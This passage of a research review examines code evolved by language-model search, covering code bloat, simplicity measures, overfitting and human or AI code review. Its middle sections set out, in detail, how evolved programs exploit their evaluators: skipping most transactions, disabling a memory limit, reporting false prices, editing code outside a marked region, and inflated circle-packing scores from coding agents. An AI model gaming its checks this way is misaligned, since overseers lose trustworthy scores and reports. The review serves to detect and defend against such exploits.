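Growth is harder to prevent if complex code sometimes scores better, and measurements of whether it does are mixed. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) examined heuristics that language models had evolved for three kinds of task. The number of tokens, the smallest units of code such as names, numbers and operators, tended to rise over a run, especially when GPT-4o wrote the code.

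More complex programs tended to score better on bin packing and on black-box optimization, where a program searches for the minimum of an unknown function. Simpler programs did better on the traveling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Complexity rose on that problem too, which fits the definition of bloat, since one of the two systems tested had found a near-optimal heuristic within its first 20 attempts.

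These correlations don't prove that complexity helps, because scores and token counts both tend to rise during a run and would be correlated even if the extra code did nothing. The results also depended on the model. In black-box optimization, deeper nesting went with better scores when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the code and with worse scores when GPT-4o did.

*LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, used such measurements to steer the search. It trained a statistical model to predict a program's score from features of its code. Before each edit, it prompted the language model to increase or decrease the feature that mattered most to the prediction. In five runs on a set of simple test functions, the prompt was almost always to increase a feature, most often the number of branches or parameters. Van Stein and colleagues warn that this trend is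 specific to the benchmark. On such a task, though, a team that wants readable code has to resist changes that are predicted to raise the score.

### Ways to keep evolved code simple

The oldest remedy is a penalty on size. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes the mildest form, in which the smaller of two programs with equal scores wins. This can't directly lower the best score, but it still favors a program that scores slightly higher and is 50 lines longer. A stronger penalty would favor the shorter program, but Xu, Liu and Ong (2025) caution in *EvoSpeak*, a study of evolved scheduling rules for factories, that strict size control can make the population less diverse or discard pieces that would have become useful later.

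Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, used a penalty on free parameters, the numbers that the system fits to data. Their system, DisCo, evolves programs that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It selects on the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of free parameters, *n* the number of observations and *L* the probability that the program gives to the observed choices. Lower is better. With 100 observations, one more parameter adds 4.6 points, so it has to make the data at least ten times as probable to pay for itself.

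DisCo's programs mostly beat the standard models in the field on this measure, so the penalty is compatible with good predictions. But Kwon and colleagues did not run the search without the penalty, so they can't say how much simpler it made the programs. The penalty also doesn't count constants that the language model writes directly into the code. Asking for simplicity in the prompt is even easier, but when they removed that request, the average BIC rose only from 221.2 to 224.6, which is within the variation between runs.

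#### Selecting for score and simplicity together

A search can keep every program that no other program beats on both score and size, instead of combining the two in one number. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve this way to evolve programs that predict how people and language models play repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The search rewarded accurate predictions and low Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how hard code is to understand.

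For each kind of player, the search found many programs that predicted about equally well but differed in complexity, so the researchers could take the simplest one scoring within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. They could also describe these programs in words. The program for human players counts how often the opponent has made each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks what the opponent tends to play after each move.

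This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it shows directly that much of the complexity was unnecessary. A team could apply the same rule to a scheduling policy and decide in advance how much performance it would give up for simpler code. However, Wang and colleagues estimated simplicity with a formula and did not test whether other readers found the chosen programs easier to understand.

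#### Small editable regions

FunSearch keeps the skeleton of a program fixed and evolves only the critical part, so the search can't tangle the rest. *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming* (2024) describes how a team used it this way to evolve scoring functions for problems from Google's Hash Code contest.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran three of the frameworks in EvoTrace on ten problems in computer systems, such as balancing load between processors. The code that needed to evolve was often small, for example the core of a scheduler, and they report that they readily understood the solutions to all ten problems. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own understanding of problems they knew well. They expect future searches to change several components at once, and they leave open how to keep that code interpretable.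 Even a small region of code can be hard to understand, since all of c14's difficulty is in seven lines.

#### Pruning by ablation

Ablation means removing one part of a program and running the evaluator again. If the score doesn't drop, the part can be left out. In EvoTrace, one edit deleted the final phase of a geometry program and the score went up, though the same edit also changed several constants.

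DisCo prunes during the search. It looks for parameters that nearly duplicate others or hardly vary between people, asks the language model to remove them, and keeps the simpler version if it scores about as well. In a test on one psychology task, using a filter that rejected invalid programs, pruning made no clear difference to the final score. From one starting model, the average BIC was 221.2 with pruning and 218.1 without it. From another, it was 221.3 with pruning and 222.3 without it. When the filter was removed, pruning made the results steadier from one starting model and more erratic from the other. The test did not measure program size.

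The timing of pruning may also matter. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites an older finding that removing inactive code in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse. Pruning only the final program avoids that problem.

Pruning can also make a program less safe, because the evaluator shows only that a line makes no difference on the cases it tries. The line might guard against a rare input. The spare lines in c12, for example, might matter in a system that could run out of bins. Before deleting a line, an engineer needs to either show that it can never matter or test the program on unusual cases.

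#### Separating structure from constants

The language model can write the structure of a program and leave the numbers to an ordinary optimizer. LLaMEA-HPO, one of the systems in *Code Evolution Graphs*, prompts the model to list every tunable number as a named parameter of the function. According to *irace-evo* (2025), this approach needs up to 20 times fewer language-model queries and remains competitive on tasks including bin packing.

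Having all the tuned constants in one place makes it easy for an auditor to vary them and record how sensitive the score is to each. EvoTrace's tuning test shows that a team can also do this after the search. Grouping the constants doesn't explain their values, but it makes clear which numbers came from tuning and which belong to the problem.

### Is length the right measure?

Under a length limit, c14 would have been approved before c12, although c12 is the one people can understand. Other common measures also rank the two in the wrong order. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a program. c12 has nine score bands, so it needs at least eight conditional tests and has a complexity of at least nine. c14 has no branches, so its complexity is one, the lowest possible value.

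Halstead effort looks at symbols instead:

effort = (*a*/2) · (*B*/*b*) · (*A* + *B*) · log₂(*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the number of different operators and *A* is the total number of times they occur, while *b* and *B* are the same counts for operands, which are the variables and constants. The Borg formula uses three operators six times and two operands six times, so its effort is about 125. The effort formula counts every subtraction the same way, including the one in c14's last line that makes the rule so hard to follow.

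Xu and colleagues argue that schedulers find a weighted sum of a few quantities much easier to adopt and trust than a deeply nested expression. Each quantity in a weighted sum raises or lowers the score at a fixed rate, whatever the others are, while its effect in a nested expression can depend on all the rest. A long list of separate conditions is also easier to follow than a nested expression, because a reader can check the conditions one at a time.

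Finally, a line count excludes code that the program calls from elsewhere. In EvoTrace, edits that added or removed an outside library were rare but had 3.6 times the odds of improving the score, although the AI-assigned labels for this type of edit proved unreliable in a human check. One such edit added JAX and Optax, two numerical libraries, and raised the score on a mathematical task by 0.99. Each import takes a single line, but it makes the program's behavior depend on the library's code and installed version.

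## Does the code solve the task or exploit its evaluator?

Short, readable code can score highly and still be wrong. It may exploit the evaluator without doing the task at all, or it may overfit and do the task well only on the cases used in the search.

An auditor needs different tests for the two faults. A scheduler that leaves out most of its jobs will also score well on new workloads if the same evaluator scores them, so exposing the fault requires fixing the evaluator. An overfitted scheduler places every job, so checking its output reveals nothing wrong, but its score drops when the workload changes.

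### How one exploit takes over a search

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three evolutionary search methods 40 times on each of five tasks. One task was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The order matters because transactions that use the same data can hold each other up. The best program from one method, AdaEvolve, scored 5.06 times as high as the baseline. The baseline was the best of many programs that the same language model wrote independently, without evolution, using the same number of tokens.

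AdaEvolve's program scheduled 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator did not check that all of them were included. Cheng and colleagues, who studied the same task, note that maximizing throughput is equivalent to minimizing the schedule's total time. This equivalence holds only if the schedule contains every transaction.

Selection then spreads such a program, because high scorers become the parents of later programs and a genuine improvement of a few percent ranks far below an exploit that raises the score fivefold. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. In the worst run that Oved and colleagues found, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third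 of all candidates reached its score.

Choosing the best of many runs makes the problem worse. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with an exploit as their best program, but one was enough to produce the headline result. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs and counted only those that placed all 300 transactions, AdaEvolve's advantage over the baseline fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02. The third method, EvoX, stayed at 1.04 because its best programs had placed every transaction.

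They also checked what the evaluators for the other tasks would accept:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (copying data between clouds) | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 |
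| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks check the answer itself. In the Heilbronn problem, for example, the program has to place points inside a triangle, and the evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside it. The PRISM exploit was the most common, but the logs recorded the share of requests answered, so the researchers could filter those programs out before comparing methods. Without the filter, the best program from each of the three methods would have been an exploit.

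The choice of proposer also affects which exploits appear. The results above are from runs with GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, all 118 winning transaction schedulers they checked placed every transaction, but three winning Cloudcast programs still misstated their price.

Better models may not reduce exploits. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced exploits at higher rates on circle packing, a task where the other study found none. Ishibashi's proposers were coding agents with access to the file system, which gives a program more ways to interfere with its evaluation and may explain the difference.

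### What would a reader have seen?

A language model stores information about every token of its prompt in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for discarding most of that cache. Each rule scores the tokens and keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores. The seed program did the selection with this line:

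`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

In two runs, the search produced a top program with a slightly shorter line:

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)`

`argpartition` lists the positions of all the tokens, with the *k* highest-scoring ones last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those *k*. With five tokens scoring 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and *k* set to 2, the original line returns the positions of the second and fourth tokens. The shorter line returns all five positions, so the evolved rules discarded no tokens.

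Both programs scored 95.6 on RULER, a benchmark for long texts, when they had to discard 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache. The researchers were suspicious of such a close result, so they checked which tokens the rules had kept, and then found the missing characters in the code. With the original ending restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best rule in the study.

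Anyone who knows this function could have found the fault by reading the code, since it returns all the tokens when it should select only some. But missing code is easy to overlook, and the fault is more obvious in the edit that introduced it, which deletes five characters, than in the finished program. This is another reason to give reviewers the search history along with the code.

Other exploits look harmless to a reader who doesn't know the evaluator. Cheng and colleagues describe a program for their Prism task, which assigns language models to graphics processors. The program deleted the variable holding the memory limit, so any use of the limit caused an error, which the program caught before carrying on. Error handlers are good practice in most software, so a reviewer could tell that this one switched off the memory limit only by noticing that the variable was missing.

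They also report an exploit in load balancing for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks called experts, spread over several processors. A balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and where to put them. One program achieved a very even load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The evaluator measured how evenly work was distributed but did not require every expert to stay in use. Someone who runs such models would know that the models need all their experts and might well object to the zeros, so a reader needs to know the task more than the evaluator to spot this exploit.

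Cloudcast's false prices are the hardest to see. The program plans how to copy data from one cloud region to several others at the lowest cost. It returns routes and details of each link, including its price. The simulator calculated the bill from those returned prices, when it should have used the prices in the network it had given the program. A plan could therefore deliver all the data and be billed at a fraction of the true cost.

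A reader would have little reason to object to code that changes link prices, because routing programs often adjust prices internally to steer traffic away from busy links. The adjustment is an exploit only because the simulator calculates the bill from the adjusted prices. Rerunning the program doesn't reveal the problem either, since the simulator repeats the false bill. Oved and colleagues had to compare the program's copy of the network with the original to detect the exploit. It had raised EvoX's advantage on this task from 1.05 to 1.08, an increase small enough to pass for a real improvement.

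The transaction scheduler may also be hard to judge from its code. A program can leave out 297 transactions without any line that explicitly skips them, for example because a loop ends too early. Counting the transactions in the schedule immediately reveals the omission.

People discovered both the cache exploit and the scheduling exploit from the programs' outputs. In the cache example, reading the code then revealed the cause and how to fix it. This is an advantage of code, but the third premise of the argument for readable code is the stronger claim that people who understand a policy can find its faults. These examples mostly support the claim that people can find a fault's cause once they have other evidence that the fault exists.

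### Programs that do well only on familiar cases

Programming contests offer a convenient test for overfitting because the organizers keep some test cases private. Pelleriti and colleagues took contest runs from EvoTrace, their dataset of evolutionary searches, and rescored the programs on the private cases. For each of 30 pairings of a framework and a problem, they compared the seed program with the one that had the best public score. That program's public score could not be lower than the seed's, but its private score could be higher or lower. A large drop means more than 200 points on the contest site's rating scale.

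| Framework | Pairings scored | Private score rose | No change | Small drop | Large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The private score rose in only 9 of the 30 pairings and fell in another 9. Most of the drops were tiny, some only a few points, but three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the private cases while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public ones.

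Anyone who saw only the public scores would have approved both programs. The scores don't show whether a program did worse because it relied on patterns in the public cases or because it crashed or ran out of time on some private ones. Either way, whoever deploys it gets a worse program than the seed.

#### Evolved packing rules on other data

With the bin-packing rules c12 and c14, we can ask whether a reader could have predicted such a failure. Sim and colleagues tested five evolved rules, including these two, and five handwritten ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 datasets. BestFit, the old rule that picks the fullest bin with enough room, did best overall and came first or tied for first on 10 of the 12 datasets. The rule c12 came second overall but won no dataset outright.

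c14 was the worst of the ten rules on every dataset. In only one of the 6,064 problems did it use as few bins as the best rule. One dataset even had the same bin capacity that FunSearch had used to evolve c14, and item sizes from the same family of distributions, though with different parameters. c14 came last there too.

c12's good result is easy to explain from its code, which takes the first bin that would have at least 22 units left whenever no bin fits tightly. Many of the 12 datasets have bins with a capacity of 1,000 or more, where 22 units is almost nothing. Nearly every bin with room for the item then gets the same score, and the item goes into the first one. On such data c12 behaves almost exactly like FirstFit, which is a good general rule. A reader could have worked this out in advance.

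c14's formula also contains a warning. It adds three terms, each of which divides the square of an amount of space by a different power of the item's size: the size itself, its square and its cube. If someone measures everything in a unit ten times smaller, all the sizes become ten times larger. The first term then grows tenfold, the second stays the same and the third shrinks to a tenth. The balance between the terms changes, even though the bins and items are the same.

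This can change the decision. The two halves of the invented example below describe the same item and bins in different units.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Empty bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| c14's score for an item of size 10 | −499.9 | 222.4 | 167.5 |
| Free space in the smaller unit | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
| c14's score for the same item, now size 100 | −4,909.1 | 2,383.8 | 2,424.3 |

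In the first unit the item goes into bin 2, and in the second it goes into the empty bin. A packing rule shouldn't depend on whether someone measures in centimeters or millimeters. A careful reader can find this fault in the formula without running anything, and could then refuse to use c14 on bins of a different size. But the units can't fully explain c14's poor results, since it also came last on the dataset with its original bin capacity. Learning the full extent of its weakness required testing it on other data.

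c14 did very well on the items it was evolved for, and nobody had designed it for these 12 datasets. An operator whose workload never changes might be happy with it. If the workload can change, however, BestFit is safer, and it has no constants that could go out of date.

### How to close the gaps

The simplest defense is to check the output before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues changed their evaluator so that a rule that selects individual tokens must return exactly as many positions as the memory budget allows, all distinct and in range. Cheng and colleagues changed their load-balancing evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert. The two mathematical tasks in the comparison of search methods had output checks from the start, and none of the 240 runs on those tasks ended with an exploit.

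An evaluator also needs a rule for programs that fail the check. Poudel and colleagues treat them as invalid, so that they can't enter the archive with a high score. Cheng and colleagues advise giving them a reduced score instead of zero, because a broken program can contain a good idea. In one of their searches, a program that timed out after 600 seconds became the best of the run after it was repaired. The two approaches conflict when a program fails by skipping work. If a scheduler scores five times the baseline this way, halving its score would still leave it in first place, so the penalty would have to be larger than anything the exploit can gain.

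#### Keep the scoring out of the program's reach

An output check is of little use if the program can change the data the check relies on. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) evolved code that trains a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. They measured quality by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A program could reach the target at once by redefining the loss or choosing easier text.

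Their evaluator therefore inserts its own settings just before each run. It fixes the training data, the test data and the length of the test passages, and replaces whatever loss function the program contains. It also prevents changes to the masks that control which parts of the text the model can see. Replacing the loss function rules out legitimate improvements to it as well, but Jin and colleagues consider this necessary. The same approach would have prevented the false prices in Cloudcast, because the simulator would have taken prices from its own copy of the network instead of from the program.

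Limiting what the search may edit can also reduce exploits. Cheng and colleagues saw more exploits, and subtler ones, when the proposer could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make small edits to a marked region. Full rewrites produced both the program that deleted the memory limit and a Cloudcast program that cut costs by 90% by not sending some of the data.

But markers in a file protect code only if the search software enforces them. In a later run of 1,500 iterations, Poudel and colleagues put their token-selection function outside the editable region. The framework, OpenEvolve, did not enforce this boundary, and its standard prompt did not mention the boundary to the proposer. At iteration 1,264, an edit removed `[-k:]` from that function, and the resulting program ranked first, with the same score as the full cache.

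At iteration 1,073, the same run had found a legitimate rule that scored within about half a point of the best known one. This exploit then replaced it as the search's best result, so the researchers had to go back and report the earlier rule themselves.

#### Run the winner again, on other data

Re-execution means running a finished program separately and measuring what it does, without relying on its score from the search. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would beat the best one that had already passed, so each search needed about six re-runs instead of 200. They point out that recording one number per candidate during the search, such as the share of transactions placed, would have made even those unnecessary.

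Detecting overfitting requires testing on new cases. Cheng and colleagues evolved policies that decide when to rent cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Policies evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on unseen workloads, and using more varied patterns reduced the problem. They also recommend a separate validation set and a penalty on program length, which discourages hard-coding answers to particular cases.

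The amount of feedback the proposer gets may also matter. On the same task, the search cut costs by 7.7% when the proposer saw only the average result and by 13.0% when it also saw the five worst cases. When it saw a full breakdown of every case, the reduction fell to 10.2%, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

Teams can also add an automated reviewer, as Ishibashi and colleagues did with a second agent that inspects each candidate for exploits.

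Most of these defenses depend on someone thinking of the right check. Cheng and colleagues say it is straightforward to verify, for example, that a load balancer has scheduled all its tasks, and such a check does take only a line or two. But programs that skipped most of the work still passed the evaluators for transaction scheduling, PRISM and Cloudcast, all from a benchmark their group published. An auditor should read the evaluator as carefully as the program, and work out how a program could score well while doing as little of the task as possible.

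### Neural policies exploit their rewards too

Flawed scores cause the same problem in reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how researchers trained a neural policy on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and in one lagoon the targets reappear. The policy learned to circle there and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the policy scored about 20% more than human players.

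In another case, researchers trained policies to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and rewarded damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units can regenerate their shields. The policies learned to let these units recover and then attack them again, because that earned more reward than destroying them. After the researchers fixed this flaw, the policies learned to break the simulator.

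Nobody could have found either exploit by reading the network's weights, but anyone watching the boat would have seen the problem within a minute. Checks on behavior work the same way for programs and neural policies. For example, a count of scheduled transactions is equally informative whether code or a network produced the schedule.

The two forms differ more in how an exploit can be fixed. The researchers who found the missing `[-k:]` could restore it and run the same program again to see how good the rule was. A neural policy has no such line to restore, so although its developers can correct the reward, they usually have to train the policy again and check whether it exploits another gap.

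Code also has the disadvantage that it can do more than a network. A neural policy normally receives numbers and returns an action, so it can exploit only what its actions affect. An evolved program may also be able to delete a variable, catch an error or change the data the evaluator uses, as the programs for Prism and Cloudcast did. None of these studies trained a neural policy against the same faulty evaluators, so they don't show which form produces more exploits or makes them harder to detect.

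However, developers can choose not to give a program this extra freedom. A function as narrow as Borg's has no more opportunity to interfere with its evaluator than a network would in the same role.

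## Do people and models who read the code find its faults?

The argument for readable code depends on people being able to find faults in a policy they understand. In the cases described so far, people mostly noticed an exploit in a program's output and read the code afterwards to find the cause. Researchers have tested readers more directly by giving them code or models with known faults and counting how many they find. Most of these experiments used ordinary programs or simple statistical models, so they are only indirect evidence about evolved code.

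### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, a simple formula that adds or subtracts an amount for each feature of the apartment. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some people saw the formula, so any difference in behavior between the two groups came from seeing it.

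The shortest version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this version predicted the model's output much better than the others did, so the formula succeeded by the test of simulatability.

However, the model makes a large mistake on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first, second and fourth experiments, participants who saw the formula corrected this mistake less than those who saw only the prediction. There was no difference in the third, where people wrote down their own price before they saw the model. Seeing the formula seems to have distracted people from the odd apartment. The disadvantage disappeared among participants in the fourth experiment who were warned that the apartment was unusual.

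These were lay people judging one apartment at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for flaws in the formula. Seeing it hindered them, but it helped the researchers, who searched it for weaknesses. They noticed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. They say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

This suggests that reading a scheduling policy's code is most useful before release, when an engineer can use it to construct difficult inputs. An operator who watches individual decisions may do better to form an expectation before looking at the code.

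### How many bugs do reviewers find?

Code review is closer to what an auditor does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 problems in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and asked 29 developers to review them. The developers had a median of 10 years' programming experience and could run the programs and their tests. Those who worked without help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Most of the problems concerned structure or documentation, and at most about a third were errors in what the program did.

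*First Come First Served* (2022) tested errors of that kind by having 106 people, most of them software developers, review a change to several Java files that contained two bugs. According to a comment above one function, customers at levels 2 to 4 were to get a 10% discount, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. In the other function, a missing `break` doubled the shipping charge for the UK.

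Fifty-two people found the discount bug and 50 found the shipping bug. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. People found the discount bug more often when they saw its file first (34 of 56) than when they saw it last (18 of 50). The faulty discount function is only about ten lines long, so readers can miss a fault even in a short function.

Extra reviewers help if they miss different things. If each reviewer has a 49% chance of finding a bug and the chances are independent, two reviewers will both miss it 26% of the time, and three will all miss it 13% of the time. The chances are not independent when recognizing a bug takes specialist knowledge that none of the reviewers has.

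Evolved code is harder to review in one respect, because nobody has written down what each line is for. The discount bug contradicts a comment that states what the function should do, but a reader of the packing rule c12 sees the thresholds 7 and 21 and has no document that gives the right values. However, an evolved program comes with an evaluator, so a reviewer who suspects a line can often change it and test the effect.

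### Following a rule and judging it

A code metric would help auditors if it predicted how well people understand a program. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested one simple metric, the number of operations needed to work out a model's answer for a given input. In the study, 1,000 people worked out answers by hand, and also how an answer would change if the input changed slightly. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. The study used types of model that researchers usually consider interpretable, not evolved programs.

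By this measure, the effort depends on the situation as well as the code. Once a reader knows a job's two resource shares, applying the Borg formula to one machine takes six operations. Working out which of 1,000 machines it will pick takes 6,000 operations, plus the comparisons.

Even a reader who gets all the arithmetic right may be unable to say whether a decision is a mistake. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, describe a system that searches for short programs to schedule factory jobs, without using a language model to write them. One of the resulting programs begins with this test:

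1.00 + 0.79·*LD* − 0.84·*AM* + 1.20·*AO* − 0.84·*JD* − 1.84·*ST* > 0

The five variables describe the state of the factory. *AM*, for example, is the share of machines that are available, and *ST* measures how evenly the shortest remaining operations are balanced. If the test is true, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If not, a second test of the same form decides between the job with the fewest operations left and the one with the shortest processing time.

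If all five variables are 0.5 (values invented for illustration), the sum is 0.235, so the job with the most work remaining goes first. If *ST* rises to 0.7, the sum falls to −0.133. The second test then gives 0.307, and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left. A reader can check this arithmetic but can't tell from it whether the switch is sensible, because an optimizer chose the weights and the reader has nothing to compare them with.

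Hu and colleagues call their programs human-readable. When they discuss interpretability, they rely on the simple form of the tests, a limit on the program's depth and an explanation written by ChatGPT, but give no results from human readers.

### A second agent as the reviewer

Language models can read far more code than people can, but they also need to know what the code should do to find its faults. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in a set of Python functions on every run. Another set contained code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough.

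When four models from three families reviewed such functions, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much outside knowledge the bug required. These rates are rough because each experiment had only five functions. Readers needed the same kind of outside knowledge to spot the flaw in the load balancer that left most of its experts idle. A written specification can give a model or a person this knowledge.

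Ishibashi and colleagues added a machine reviewer to the search. Once a candidate has a score, a second agent inspects its code in a separate session and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. The search can't use flagged candidates as parents. The reviewer was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheaper model than the GPT-5.2-Codex that wrote the programs in the table below.

The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. Candidates and flags are averages over two runs, and the score is the best valid one from either run.

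| Could the proposer look up past attempts? | Reviewer | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | On | 338 | 26 | 2.63599 |
| No | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| Yes | On | 568 | 92 | 2.63110 |
| Yes | Off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved results with this proposer, but the best scores were no higher with the reviewer than without it. Reviewing used part of a fixed token budget, so the search could produce about a quarter fewer candidates. When the cheaper model wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged nothing, and searches without the reviewer scored higher.

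The exploits were real, however. Without the reviewer, the highest raw scores exceeded 10 billion. The researchers afterwards discarded every score above 3, a rule that can't reject a valid answer. The total area of the 26 circles can't exceed the area of the square, which is 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88.

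On this task, a one-line check removes the most extreme exploits without anyone reading the code. A reviewer could be useful for exploits that would pass the check, such as one that scored 2.7.

The study reports how many programs the agent flagged but not how often it was wrong. Some of the 92 flagged programs may have been legitimate, and the agent may have missed some exploits. Measuring either error would require programs that had already been checked by other means, such as the transaction schedulers that Oved and colleagues reran.

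Missing an exploit is the more serious error, because a single exploit can take over a search. A reviewer that catches 95 out of 100 exploits still leaves five that could do so. The search may also drift toward exploits that look legitimate, since the reviewer misses those.

In another part of their experiment, Tufano and colleagues gave developers a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as a starting point. ChatGPT's reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems. The developers' final reviews identified a median of 50%, the same as without help, and took no less time.

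The developers kept most of ChatGPT's comments and looked mainly at the places it pointed to. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who worked alone. This matters because extra reviewers are useful only if they look in different places. Current models would probably catch more of the planted problems, but people might then rely on them even more. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only after the person has finished their own.

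### Does the explanation match the code?

A plain-language explanation can save an auditor a lot of work if it describes the program accurately. But some explanations are wrong, such as the comment in the EoH packing rule that calls a bonus for large bins a penalty.

EvoSpeak, the system that Xu and colleagues built for factory scheduling, gives evolved rules to ChatGPT and asks it to explain them. In a sample of its output, one heading deals with due dates and slack, which is the time a job can spare before it is late. Under that heading, ChatGPT describes one rule as using "slack and transport times." With shorter variable names and one redundant step removed, the rule is

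score = max(*T*, *P*) · [min(max(*N*, *X* + *T*), max(*T*, *P*)) + *W* + *T*] · max(min(max(*Q*, *T*), *W*), *P*)

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T* | Transport time |
| *P* | Processing time of the operation |
| *X* | Median processing time of the next operation |
| *N* | Number of operations the job still needs |
| *W* | Amount of work in the queue |
| *Q* | Number of operations in the queue |

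The rule uses transport time but not slack or due dates. If a customer moved a deadline forward by a week, the score would stay the same, but a manager who trusted the explanation would expect the job's priority to change.

A correct explanation is possible. The score never falls when one of the six quantities rises, because none of them can be negative and the formula only adds, multiplies and picks the larger or smaller of two values.

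The same output describes another rule as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work. It doesn't mention that the rule subtracts the number of operations in the queue from itself, which always gives zero, so any term multiplied by the result is also zero.

Xu and colleagues report no accuracy measurements for the explanations, and a single sample can't show how common such errors are. They used ChatGPT 4.0, and newer models may do better. Some errors are easy to catch automatically. An auditor can run a text search to check that a rule contains the variables its explanation mentions, and can rerun the rule with one input changed to check that the score moves in the direction described.

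#### Following a whole search

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows the code of evolved programs, draws all the programs in a search as a family tree, and displays the proposer's description of each edit. By default, it highlights any program that scores at least 15% higher than its parent. That threshold would catch an exploit that raises the score fivefold but could miss one that gains a few percent from false prices. A chat assistant explains programs and attaches notes to particular lines, so readers can check its statements more easily than they could check a separate summary.

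Twelve people with experience in algorithm design or optimization tried EvoMaestro and an older interface on searches of about 50 programs. One task was to identify programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. Of these experiments, this is the most direct test of people reading evolved code, but Liang and colleagues report only the participants' ratings, not whether they identified the right programs.

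On a seven-point scale, people gave EvoMaestro a median rating of 7 for help in finding abnormal code and gave the older interface a 5. The chat assistant's explanations also got a median of 7. These ratings measure how helpful people found the tool, and a wrong explanation can still make people feel well informed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that generated explanations may be plausible but incorrect, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field.

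The tool's overview has a similar weakness because, by default, it compares programs using the proposer's descriptions and reasoning. Programs with similar descriptions can therefore appear close together even if their code does different things. Users can switch to a comparison based on the code.

One co-author, an experienced user of the older interface, had routinely pasted evolved code into ChatGPT and asked for the idea behind it instead of reading the code. He later used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days to guide a search that produced more than 200 programs, without writing any code himself. If experts work this way, the accuracy of the explanation matters as much as the readability of the code. An untrustworthy proposer could also write code or comments that mislead a reader.

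### Who has to read what?
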